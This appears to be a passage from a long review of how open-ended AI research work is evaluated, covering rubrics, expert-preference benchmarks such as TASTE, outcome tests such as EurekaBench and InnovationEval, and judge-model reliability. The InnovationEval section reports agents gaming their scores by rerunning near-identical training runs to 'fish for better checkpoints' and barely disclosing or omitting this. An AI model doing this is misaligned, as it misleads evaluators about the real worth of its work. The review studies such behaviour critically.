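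Negative weights for irrelevant material help, and so does counting a response as successful if it meets any one criterion. TutorCaseBench uses this rule because its criteria describe alternative ways to help the same student. The rule avoids rewarding a tutor for listing every approach, but it makes success by luck more likely. If a poor response has a 20% chance of meeting each of five criteria, independently, it has a 67% chance of meeting at least one.

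### Rubrics drafted by models

Expert rubrics are slow and expensive to write, so evaluators often have a language model draft them. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a simple method in which the model is given the question but no sample responses or reference answer. The model identifies what a strong answer would cover and how weak ones are likely to fail, then writes four to seven criteria that a grader can check separately.

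A model writing a rubric may leave out whatever it does not know. A model that overlooks parents' help when answering the revision question may also overlook it when writing the rubric. According to *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers*, generated rubrics have fallen short of expert ones in comparisons where the model had no reference solution. FinAutoRubric attributes this partly to missing values, because the other generators it tested named most of the experts' criteria but left the values out. An answer can meet a criterion such as "states the company's revenue growth" with any figure, right or wrong.

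Better methods narrow the gap between generated and expert rubrics. FinAutoRubric's generator includes the expert's value in more criteria than other generators do, and its scores follow those from expert rubrics about as closely as the best alternative's. *Rubricon* (2026) revises a draft rubric based on how it scores sample responses, which can reveal criteria that do not work as intended. It still recommends that experts review every generated rubric. Using a model to polish expert criteria can also do harm. When Sharma and colleagues had a model expand and rephrase theirs, agreement between the judge model and human graders fell by 15 to 22 points on a 100-point scale, whereas adding a few short examples to the criteria improved it slightly.

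It is also unclear how to tell whether a generated rubric is good enough. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) describes the existing tests. Some compare the wording of the generated rubric with that of an expert's rubric. Others measure how closely the two rubrics' scores for the same responses correlate, or check that the generated rubric separates physicians' responses from deliberately poor ones. Two rubrics could rank a set of responses in the same order and still miss different errors, so these tests are better at identifying bad rubrics than at confirming that a rubric is good.

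Into the Unknown combines the two approaches. Claude Opus 5 drafted the task descriptions and rubrics from what the scientists had said they wanted, and the scientists then made 112 edits. One draft criterion for a model of atomic energies required a particular software setting. The scientist replaced it with the physical requirement behind the setting, that an isolated atom should have zero energy. Another required the agent to justify its method from a narrow specialist literature, which the scientist widened to include physics, chemistry and applied mathematics. Both draft criteria would have penalised some good work. The scientists may have missed other problems of this kind, but the drafts did not obviously favour Claude Opus 5. It was one of the nine agents, and none of its submissions passed any of the three conditions, even under the 90% rule.

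### Conditions that leave the conclusion open

Experts can avoid some of these problems by stating conditions that an answer must meet without saying what it should conclude. For the revision question, a rubric could require the response to give an estimate or explain why the records cannot support one, to state the assumptions behind its conclusion, and to claim no more than the evidence allows. An answer that gives an estimate and one that proposes an experiment could then both pass, but an answer that presents the 28-point gap as the effect would still fail. However, the grader must then judge whether the evidence supports a claim, which takes more expertise than checking for the word "keenness".

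A rubric can also focus on mistakes. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* notes that the ways to be wrong are often fewer and easier to list than the ways to be right. But a rubric made up only of penalties rewards saying very little. Under Rao and Callison-Burch's formula for such rubrics, the score starts at 1 and falls with each fault, so an empty response gets full marks. A workable rubric therefore also needs some positive criteria.

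Lee and colleagues tested how much of the scientists' judgement such conditions can capture. They gave the scientists three AI-written follow-ups to each paper, without saying which agents wrote them, and compared the scientists' comments with the rubrics.

| What the scientists commented on | Number of comments | Share that the rubrics covered |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper achieved the goal of the follow-up | 41 | 100% |
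| Major weaknesses that a reviewer would raise | 133 | 94% |
| Scientific quality and impact compared with the original paper | 73 | 75% |

The judge's verdicts also matched all 41 comments about the goal. This is good evidence that the rubrics can be used to identify papers that fall short, but no submission passed, so it doesn't show that they can also be used to identify successful ones.

The comments on quality that the rubrics missed, or that the judge got wrong, mostly required subjective judgement. One scientist complained that a paper did not guide the reader through its findings. Another found that a follow-up paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had led to the new method. The rubric had two criteria on this point, but the judge passed both because the paper discussed a lot of earlier research. Lee and colleagues conclude that their rubrics can check a scientist's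 minimum conditions, but judging scientific merit still requires an expert to read the paper.

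## Using the judgement of experts as the standard

Since rubrics cannot fully capture scientific merit, some evaluators treat expert judgement as the standard. Journals, funding bodies and universities already do this when they decide what to publish, what to fund and whom to hire. A poor choice of project can waste months, so it would be useful to have a model that predicts which proposals experienced researchers would favour on reflection, even if nobody could prove the researchers right.

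Evaluators use expert judgement in two ways. They can ask experts to grade what a model produces, such as a study design. They can also have the model and the experts judge the same material, then score the model on how closely its verdicts match theirs. The second method creates an answer key where none existed. For example, evaluators can record which of two proposals a researcher preferred and use that as the correct answer, but another researcher may have preferred the other proposal.

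### How TASTE collects preferences

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models can predict researchers' preferences between proposals in AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent harm from AI systems. They built the benchmark as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals, three for each of 45 research questions.
2. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field took part, four for each question. Working alone, each scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and reported weak, medium or strong confidence.
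3. The four researchers split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements, and both members then revised their own scores.
4. Baig and colleagues kept comparisons in which one researcher, strongly confident after discussion, had scored two proposals at least two points apart. There were 166.
5. They let no proposal appear more than ten times, because one had appeared in 40 comparisons. This left 92 comparisons of 50 proposals.

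Baig and colleagues checked each preference against the scores of two outside researchers, who had discussed the same question separately. Discussion partners would have been a poor check, because one might have persuaded the other. The table shows how often the outside researchers agreed, for proposals that answered the same question, before Baig and colleagues required a two-point gap.

| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
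|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

The headline increase in agreement, from 53% to 68%, combines the effects of discussion and filtering for confidence. Without the filter, agreement fell slightly after discussion. Among strongly confident researchers, it rose by 9 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 8 points because there were only about 70 comparisons on each side.

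Other results support discussion more strongly. For proposals that answered different questions, with the two-point gap required, agreement among confident researchers rose from 59% before discussion to 79% after. Averaging the discussion partners' original scores did not raise agreement, which suggests that talking does more than cancel out random errors.

Baig and colleagues also used a model to classify 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions. In 32% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal or did not know of earlier work, or both found the text confusing. A conversation can fix most of these problems. Another 44% came from different expectations about what would work, or from different views on how much importance, feasibility and novelty should count. In one discussion, a researcher defended a proposal as a simple first step while her partner found it unoriginal, and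 both kept their rankings.

### What the gap between models and researchers shows

On the final 92 comparisons, the outside researchers agreed with the recorded preference 77% of the time, leaving out ties. The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The standard error of the model's score is:

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 92) ≈ 0.051

The standard error of Fable 5's 60% score is about 5 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 50% to 70%. The benchmark is too small to rank the models, and Fable 5's first place may be partly due to luck. The 19 models averaged 52%, and if all of them had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60% on average. However, Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and it rose by as much when the model scored proposals one at a time, a pattern that luck is less likely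 to explain.

The researchers' lead of 17 points would have a standard error of about 7 if the comparisons were independent, but they are not, because four proposals appear ten times each. On the 52 comparisons without those four, the researchers scored about 70% and Fable 5 scored 62%, a gap smaller than its standard error. TASTE is therefore moderate evidence that researchers predict one another better than these models do, but we can't tell from it by how much.

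Part of the gap also seems to come from models not following the instructions. Baig and colleagues asked everyone to judge a proposal's content and not how well it answered the question. Models often didn't follow this instruction when both proposals answered the same question. On those 18 comparisons, Fable 5 scored 31% with the question visible, against 69% on the other 74. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models on the 18 by an average of 17 points.

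The 77% figure is not the human ceiling, the highest score a model can be expected to reach when the labels are human judgements that partly disagree. Suppose each researcher independently matches an underlying consensus on a share p of comparisons. Two researchers agree when both match it or both miss it, so:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.77, which gives p ≈ 0.87

A model that always gave the consensus answer would then score about 87%, well above the researchers' agreement with one another. The true ceiling could be higher or lower, because the researchers were probably not equally reliable or fully independent.

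One objection to TASTE is that nobody had long to think. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. More time might change both the researchers' and the models' verdicts. The models also had no one to discuss the proposals with, so it is fairer to say that single models did worse than researchers who had discussed the proposals.

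The benchmark keeps only cases that one researcher found clear, but a laboratory choosing between projects often faces close calls. On the unfiltered judgements, the researchers agreed little more often than they would by chance. Filtering also concentrated the labels among a few researchers. One supplied 38 of the 92 preferences and another 27, so a model's score depends largely on how well it predicts two people.

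### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Experts disagree most about conclusions, so LMCA, one of the benchmarks in Cooper and colleagues' index of conceptual reasoning, is based on ratings of arguments. It contains 560 texts defending positions on subjects such as philosophy and the risks of AI, and 1,461 arguments against them. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), who describe an earlier version in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, point out that few big philosophical debates have been settled, but that both sides often recognise the same arguments as important.

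One example is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". But that premise only describes what she believes, and three raters gave the objection between 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Another critic objects that the second premise is the moral one, because calling all her beliefs true means endorsing her moral beliefs. The raters gave this objection between 0.95 and 1. They could make both judgements without deciding whether moral conclusions can ever follow from facts. Claude Opus 4 badly misjudged the first objection, rating it 0.9.

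Raters score each argument on several qualities, including how central its target is to the position and how strongly it attacks that target, and then give an overall rating. They can disagree more on the separate scores than on the overall rating. Four raters scored the strength of one objection to approval voting, in which people may vote for several candidates, from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall ratings ranged from 0.27 to 0.35.

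Rating arguments does not remove every dispute about conclusions. If a text rests on the existence of God and a critic simply denies it, a rater can hardly score the objection without taking a side on whether God exists. But stubborn disagreements most often came from different interpretations of a vague text.

To measure reliability, four to six people rated about 50 arguments independently and then discussed them for seven to eight hours. They were to change a rating only for reasons about the argument itself, not because others disagreed. Only three large disagreements remained afterwards. On one argument, raters with opposite views of the conclusion came to agree closely about the argument's strength, which the method needs raters to be able to do. Still, the raters were close colleagues, and the check compared their final ratings with one another. TASTE provides a stricter test because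 it uses researchers from outside the discussion.

Emery Cooper, one of the benchmark's creators, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments, and other people also rated some of them. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate the human ceiling at about 85. At that level, even ideal ratings would account for only about 72% (0.85 squared) of the variation in the recorded ratings, and the rest would be noise or personal taste. In August 2026 the best models still scored well below 85, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that scores would start to approach the ceiling in about a year.

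A model could also gain points without understanding the arguments. In the earlier version, model-written objections were mostly weak and long ones by the research team were almost always strong, so recognising the style of each would have helped a model grade them.

### Reviewers' scores as labels

Collecting fresh judgements is slow, so some evaluators use verdicts that experts have already given. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and includes those whose reviewers broadly agreed about soundness. A model turned each paper into a proposal by extracting the hypothesis and planned experiments and leaving out the results. Of the 1,099 proposals, 641 had high soundness scores and 458 had low ones. Twelve models judged whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis. In a second run, they had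 stricter instructions to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong.

| Instructions | Unsound proposals approved | Sound proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.0% | 91.8% |
| Strict | 19.9% | 36.2% |

Ho and colleagues describe the first row as an optimism bias. But the difference between the two columns, which would be zero for a model that guessed, is about 18 points under the standard instructions and 16 under the strict ones. On average, the strict instructions made the models reject more proposals but did not make them better at telling sound ones from unsound ones. The models could spot glaring faults. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer fit the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

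The labels have a weakness, because the reviewers had read the results and the models had not. Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone, with one researcher per proposal. The published error rates imply that these researchers agreed with the reviewers on about 260 proposals (80%), with a kappa of about 0.53. They rejected about 50 of the 119 proposals that the reviewers had considered sound.

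This suggests that good results can make a plan look better than it did beforehand, although a single expert's opinion of a plan is also unreliable. Still, the models approved 65% of the proposals that the researchers rejected, and about 63% of those that both groups rejected, so disagreement over the labels cannot explain most of the false approvals.

### Training a model on journal decisions

Journals' decisions provide far more data. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) turned published articles into short pitches containing only the research question and theoretical framing. They trained models on roughly 2,000 to 5,600 examples per field to predict which of four journal tiers had published each article, then tested them on newer articles. The best trained model's accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration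 to 85.5% in psychology, compared with 25% for guessing.

In management, they also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members, who each rated eight pitches.

| Judge | Correct tier in management |
|---|---|
| Best trained model | 59.2% |
| Experts' majority vote, without ties | 41.6% |
| Experts individually, on average | 36.2% |
| 11 leading models without this training, on average | 31.1% |

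The experts' agreement on tiers was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.047. They agreed moderately on which ideas were better, so much of the disagreement was about where one tier ends and the next begins. The untrained models had a similar problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right tier 38.8% of the time, but when it saw two pitches together, it picked the one from the better journal 77.3% of the time. A trained version of GPT-4.1 did so 84.3% of the time, a much smaller lead than it had on the four-tier task.

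Gong and colleagues' models were trained on thousands of examples of what journals in each tier publish, while the experts relied on their own experience. The result shows that the trained models are better at predicting where an article was published, which is different from judging whether its idea is good. Journal tier also depends on how well the authors carried out the study, which neither the experts nor the models could see. Every pitch came from a published article, so the test does not cover ideas that journals rejected.

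Models can predict some editorial decisions without this kind of training. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) found that finance papers a model scored one standard deviation higher were 2.9 percentage points more likely to appear in one of the top three journals within two years, where the base rate was 6.5%. Neither the authors' reputations nor the model's memory of the outcomes explained the link. But *Large language models for post-publication research evaluation* (2026) found that showing models expert ratings, or training them on those ratings, brought their own ratings closer to the experts'.

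### When experts grade the model's own research

SnyderBench has experts judge research proposed by models. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model made 15 attempts, and together they produced more than 260 usable proposals. The models received summaries of 22 papers by the political economist James Snyder, Hall's former adviser, as examples of good work.

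The graders were language models and PhD candidates in American politics. Hall and Myers chose candidates who did not know Snyder's work well. Each grader compared a model's proposal with a condensed version of a Snyder paper, without knowing which was which. The graders decided which design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which study would teach us more about something important if nobody yet knew the answers.

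GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, but designs from nearly all the leading 2026 models won more often than they lost, whether humans or models graded them. The newer models looked for natural experiments, such as a rule that affects some places and not others by accident, while older models compared states that had adopted a policy with states that had not. These results are good evidence that models have improved at research design, but weaker evidence that they now surpass a leading researcher, because many of Snyder's papers are decades old and standards for such designs have risen since.

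The graders mostly preferred Snyder's research questions, but the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. These two results are compatible. If two graders each picked Snyder's question at random 70% of the time, he would win easily, yet they would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of comparisons, the rate expected by chance. Their choices would show a general preference for his questions but not which ones were good. Hall and Myers suggest that the quality of a political science question may not be a well-defined target.

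In a smaller test in December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two proposals in the first selection round for a research fellowship without telling the selectors that a model had written them. Nobody noticed. One proposal came last, and the other came 37th out of 74. The team had picked the two from 40 candidate proposals, so the result reflects human selection as well as the model's ability.

### What agreement proves

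Experts may agree because they recognise good work, or because they follow the same fashion or make the same mistake. A model that copied their judgements would get full marks either way. *Beyond Agreement* (2025) similarly argues that researchers working on AI in education rely too heavily on agreement between raters to define the truth.

Gong and colleagues' results show how easily shared training produces agreement. Their management models, all trained on the same records, agreed with one another (kappas of 0.50 to 0.60) far more than the experts did, although each model got at least 40% of the tiers wrong. People who trained in the same departments and read the same journals may agree for similar reasons.

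Those records also go out of date. Gong and colleagues trained a model on management articles from 2015 to 2020, and it scored 46.7% on recent articles and put too many of them in the top tier. The same model trained on newer articles scored 58.3%. Some of that difference may reflect real progress in the field, but a model trained on past decisions will also learn past preferences. Gong and colleagues warn that it may inherit a bias towards incremental work and dominant approaches.

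A model can match an expert's scores by learning that person's habits. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' scores, some models began to reason about which techniques a given researcher liked. One described a researcher as a cautious scorer who marked down projects that used a lot of artificial data. This reasoning could raise a model's score without improving its judgement of research.

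Agreement is more convincing when it comes from people we would expect to disagree, as with the LMCA raters who held opposite views of a conclusion but agreed on the strength of the argument. An evaluator could look for more cases like this by recruiting graders from rival schools of thought. That test is not possible with TASTE, because its ten researchers came from one fellowship programme and one research centre in the same field.

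## Judging explanations and ideas by what they predict and produce

Experts who follow the same fashion or make the same mistake may all approve a proposal that fails when someone tries it. People who prefer to judge by results argue that an evaluator without an answer key can often get one later by taking a measurement or trying an idea. If a model says that daily revision works by improving recall, its explanation should predict the outcome of a test that nobody has run yet. If it invents a new way to train other models, someone can train a model that way and see whether that model improves. Some rubrics in Into the Unknown already included targets like these.

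Judging answers by their results allows more than one good answer, since two different ideas can both work. But evaluators have to decide which results count, and an answer that predicts well can still be a poor explanation.

### Accurate predictions from a poor explanation

We can compare three accounts of the school's results. The first is only a pattern in the records, in which students who revise daily have a pass rate 28 points higher. The other two adjust for how keen students are and estimate that revision raises the pass rate by 10 points. In the second account, revision does this by improving recall, and in the third, by helping students sleep the night before the exam. The table shows what each account predicts, assuming that an exam students don't know about doesn't affect their sleep.

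| Test | Pattern in the records | Better recall | Better sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between revisers and others next year, if habits stay the same | 28 points | 28 points | 28 points |
| Gain from revision if a lottery decides who revises | 28 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| The same gain in a surprise exam | 28 points | 10 points | 0 points |

An evaluator who checks the predictions only against next year's records will give all three accounts full marks. The lottery shows that the pattern in the records is a bad guide to what revision does, and only the surprise exam separates the recall account from the sleep account. Predictive accuracy is therefore better evidence for an explanation when the test conditions differ from those in which the model found the pattern.

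Even then, a program with thousands of fitted numbers could predict all three results without helping a teacher understand why revision works. An evaluator who cares about understanding has to test for it separately.

### How EurekaBench tests a mechanism

*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests both prediction and understanding. Ten scientists helped choose its 26 problems, which researchers have only partly solved. Ten of the problems are in neuroscience, seven are in astrophysics, and the rest are in plasma physics, computer science, geophysics and chemistry.

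Each problem starts from an observation that scientists cannot fully explain. In one, two models of a planned fusion reactor agree on how well the plasma holds its energy but differ by a factor of two on how much power it produces. An AI agent has up to four hours to investigate by running experiments, mostly in a simulator. It then submits a written explanation, a program that turns the explanation into predictions, and a log of its experiments. These go through three tests:

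1. Scientific constraints: two judge models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, check whether the mechanism contradicts basic assumptions of the field. It has to satisfy all of them.
2. Predictive accuracy: the program makes predictions about data that the agent has not seen, and each set of predictions earns between 0 and 1 point.
3. Scientific insights: the judge models answer yes-or-no questions about what someone could derive from the mechanism. There are 306 across the benchmark. For a problem about Antarctic ice shelves, one insight is why ice deforms differently when stretched and when squeezed.

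On the insight questions, the judges can run more experiments but cannot change the mechanism. They are supposed to answer yes only if they can show, step by step, how the mechanism leads to the insight, not just because the agent stated it.

The overall score for a problem is the share of available points the agent earns on the second and third tests, or zero if the mechanism fails the first by breaking even one constraint. Suppose a problem has three sets of predictions, on which the agent earns 1.5 points, and 12 insight questions, of which it satisfies four. Its score is (1.5 + 4)/(3 + 12), or about 0.37.

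| Agent | Predictive accuracy | Insights | Problems with a failed constraint (of 26) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 | 29.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 | 27.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.7% | 26.9% | 16 | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.9% | 25.9% | 17 | 19.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 28.8% | 25.2% | 16 | 12.9% |
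| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.9% | 24.4% | 15 | 14.6% |
| Human reference | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 | 63.7% |

The human reference is the best mechanism scientists have found for each problem. No agent's average predictive accuracy surpassed it, although the abstract describes agents as surpassing human scientists on this measure. The two best agents came within 1.4 points on predictive accuracy but were at least 27 points behind on insights.

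An explanation can predict what a simulation does without explaining the real system, as a problem about the worm *C. elegans* shows. The worm remembers which way to turn after reversing, however long the reversal lasts. GPT-6 Astra found a mechanism that predicted signals in the simulated nervous system. But lengthening the reversal command from 5 to 5.17 seconds changed the simulated turn signal from slightly positive to strongly negative. The agent acknowledged in its report that it had explained a memory in the simulator, not the animal's behaviour.

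### Whether the gap in insights is real

The human reference arguably had an unfair advantage, because Geng and colleagues drew some of the insight questions from what scientists had already learned about these problems, then used those scientists' mechanisms as the reference. An agent that found a different mechanism with equally valuable implications would get no credit for those that no question covered. They acknowledge this. The human reference scored 69.7%, so the questions also went beyond existing findings, but the score probably still overstates the scientists' lead.

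Comparisons between agents avoid this problem, because none of the agents supplied the questions. In astrophysics, the five Claude and GPT agents had almost the same predictive accuracy, from 67.1% to 69.8%, but insight scores from 33.6% to 63.4%. Across all the problems, when two agents differed on both scores, the more accurate one also scored higher on insights only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Random variation in either score would also weaken the link, but these results are reasonable evidence that accuracy is a poor substitute for a separate test of insight.

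The agents may also have looked for the wrong insights. They were told that a reviewer would look for insights, but not which ones. When Geng and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 the insight questions in advance for two problems, the insight part of its overall score rose by 32.5 points on one and 15.8 on the other. A general reminder that a good mechanism should be useful for future research raised it by 10.0 and 7.9 points. Some of the gap therefore reflects what the agents chose to look for, although that choice is also part of research.

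On two of the worm problems, GPT-6 Astra reported that the simulator did not supply the signals the model had to explain and that the instructions did not define them. Geng and colleagues treat the resulting failure to test the worm's behaviour as a weakness of the agents, but if this report is right, the failure was partly due to the simulator and instructions.

Other evidence suggests that the insight scores are too generous. Scientists who reviewed some of the submissions thought the judge models had been lenient. One fusion researcher rated Fable 5.1's work above the other submissions, but closer to a master's student's level than a researcher's. The main score also counts insights that the judge inferred from the agent's mechanism. When judges counted only insights that the agent had stated and deliberately tested, Fable 5.1's score fell from 42.4% to 22.7%.

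### Trying ideas that experts have already rated

The best-known attempt to compare experts' ratings with results began in 2024, when a group at Stanford had researchers rate ideas from people and from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The raters found the agent's ideas more novel. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then recruited 43 researchers to carry out a random selection of the ideas, 24 from the agent and 19 from people. All the ideas were new ways of prompting language models. Each researcher spent about 100 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper, and other experts then reviewed the papers and code. Neither the researchers nor the reviewers knew whether an idea had come from a person or the agent.

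| Average score out of 10 | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, before | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| AI ideas, before | 5.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Human ideas, after | 4.9 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| AI ideas, after | 4.7 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended with lower scores than the human ideas, but that difference was not significant when each idea counted once. The study is good evidence that the early ratings of the AI ideas were too high, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

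The reviewers' comments explain much of the drop. Before the experiments, reviewers tended to assume that a method would work, or said that their score depended on whether it did. Afterwards they could see that some methods barely beat simple alternatives. They also noticed missing comparisons and high computing requirements, which they had mostly overlooked when judging the ideas alone. The AI ideas were also less practical. Six of them required human evaluators, whom the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Removing those six ideas did not change the conclusions.

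For most measures, an idea's score before the experiments was only weakly related to its score afterwards. Among the AI ideas, the ones rated most exciting beforehand even tended to be rated less exciting afterwards. This is a reason to doubt benchmarks that treat expert ratings of proposals as the standard. But 43 ideas about prompting are a narrow sample, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is old. The final scores were also expert judgements, although these experts could see the experimental results.

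Si and colleagues proposed two ways to follow up the study: feeding experimental results back into the search for ideas, and training models to predict which ideas will work. *EurekaBench* cites *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), by some of the same researchers, as an example of the first. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) tries the second by training models to predict which of two ideas had scored higher on public leaderboards for language tasks. Small models trained this way matched or outperformed leading models. The leaderboard records contain errors, and nobody has yet shown that such a model would help a research team choose its next project.

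### Measuring an invention against a human one

Comparing an agent's invention directly with a successful human one leaves less to reviewers. In InnovationEval, a test from Epoch AI, the agent has to invent a method for improving a language model after its initial training. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, compare the result with SDPO, a recent method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. The score is the share of SDPO's improvement that the agent's method achieves:

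share of gain = (agent's method − baseline) / (SDPO − baseline)

Suppose, for illustration, that the baseline method scores 60 and SDPO scores 70. An agent whose method scores 63.5 has achieved 35% of the gain. Any method that works as well as SDPO would get full marks, so the agent does not have to rediscover SDPO itself.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen SDPO in training and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU hours. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the gain, but it made training much slower. When training times were similar, it achieved 15%, which seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

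Both agents also inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs, one of which would do well by luck. If scores vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten will beat the average by about 1.5 points even if the method does nothing. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them at all. Owen and Bye found the problem by checking the agents' work and excluded those gains, so grading by results still required someone to read the work carefully.

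The 15% figure comes from one research problem, and SDPO is a demanding comparison because it is a published success. Many researchers with the same budget might have found nothing. The result is strong evidence that these two models did not match a good human innovation on this problem, but it doesn't show how they compare with a typical researcher.

### Predicting results before the experiment

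Testing ideas is expensive, so some evaluators have models predict the results of experiments instead. *TasteVal* (2026) argues that this skill is useful because a researcher who can correctly predict a result can skip that experiment and spend the computing budget on less certain ones. Similar tests exist for the natural sciences (*SciPredict* (2026)) and for training runs of language models (*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026)). *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) cites a paper in *Nature* that found that language models can predict the results of social science experiments.

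In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), for example, the model receives a full description of the experiment, the proposed change and, where available, the results of earlier experiments in the same project. It then estimates the median gain, the value that the result is equally likely to fall above or below. The prompt also includes an instruction not to draw conclusions from the order of the experiments, from missing information or from the possibility that someone has already run this one. A model could use such clues to infer the result without understanding the method.

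Simple rules can also predict results well, so *TasteVal* compares models with two such rules. One predicts that the next experiment's score will match the last score, and the other predicts that it will match the best score so far. A model has to beat both before its accuracy is strong evidence that it understands the experiment.

Results that may have been in a model's training data are a greater problem. The newer models that Owen and Bye tested showed signs of memorising the SDPO paper, and GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing its method without attribution. A high score on published results could likewise reflect memory. EurekaBench blocks access to the original studies during the test, but Geng and colleagues cannot rule out that the studies were in the agents' training data.

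Unpublished results are much safer, though only until someone publishes them. They also avoid a subtler bias toward success. Researchers are more likely to publish a new method if it works, so a model could do well on published experiments by always predicting success. Those predictions would usually be wrong in a laboratory, where most ideas fail.

### Citations as a proxy for success

An evaluator who cannot repeat the research can use citations as a proxy for its value. They are free, cover every field and reflect what thousands of researchers found useful. Their growth in the first year or two also gives an early indication of that value.

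In one small test, researchers took 38 papers from early 2024 on using reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning. They ranked the papers by how quickly each gained citations over its first 15 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 then compared the papers' core ideas in pairs, without seeing the results. All three were about equally bad at reproducing the ranking, and longer summaries of the methods hardly helped.

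This could mean that the models judged the ideas badly or that citations are a poor measure of an idea's quality. Papers also gain citations because their authors are famous, interest in the topic surged just after they came out, or other researchers want to criticise them. The test included only papers with at least 20 citations, so the models had to rank papers that had all done fairly well. A model trained to predict citations might learn to favour crowded fields, much as one trained on journal decisions might learn to favour incremental work.

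### Luck, cost and outcomes that nobody will see

A single result is weak evidence of an idea's quality, because good ideas often fail and poor ones sometimes work. Suppose good ideas succeed 40% of the time and poor ones 20%. If a laboratory tries one of each, there is a 32% chance that only the good one succeeds and a 12% chance that only the poor one does. The rest of the time, both succeed or both fail. The laboratory would need to try about 40 of each before the expected difference in success rates was twice its standard error.

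Testing 80 ideas would cost about $230,000 before any computing costs, because wages for researchers and reviewers come to nearly $2,900 per idea at the rates that Si and colleagues paid. Repeating trials in a simulator is much cheaper. No agent's attempts at EurekaBench problems cost more than about $25 on average. But a mechanism that holds in a simulator may fail in a real worm or reactor.

Delay is harder to avoid. The researchers in the Stanford study had three months for each idea, and a developer may have released a newer model by then. Someone who wants to know whether revision at school raises earnings at 40 would have to wait more than 20 years. An evaluator could use exam results in the meantime, but would need evidence that they predict earnings.

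Some questions are about outcomes that nobody can observe, such as whether Maya, who revised and passed, would have passed without revising, or what would have happened in a world without smartphones. An evaluator can still test parts of an explanation about a world without smartphones, for example by checking whether mobile internet use grew more slowly in countries where smartphones were expensive. If it did, the explanation would be more credible, but the evaluator still wouldn't know which other devices people would have bought instead.

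## Whether language models can be trusted to grade

Scientists who reviewed some of the EurekaBench submissions thought the judge models had been lenient. The same worry applies to most ways of grading open answers, because comparing just three research systems can take thousands of verdicts, and experts usually don't have time to read every response. Adding questions averages out a judge model's random mistakes but doesn't correct a consistent preference for one kind of answer, which a model trained on the judge's scores can learn to exploit.

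### How often judges agree with experts

Some of the best evidence for judge models comes from PRBench. Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and three judge models grade responses to 101 tasks, criterion by criterion. Two of the judges, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, agreed with the experts about as much (average kappa of 0.60) as the experts agreed with each other (0.59). Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with the experts slightly less (0.54).

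On this evidence, a good judge model could replace one of the experts without making the grades much less consistent. The grades could still be wrong, since the experts often disagreed. The task also suits a judge model, because other experts had already decided what mattered and written it as yes-or-no criteria.

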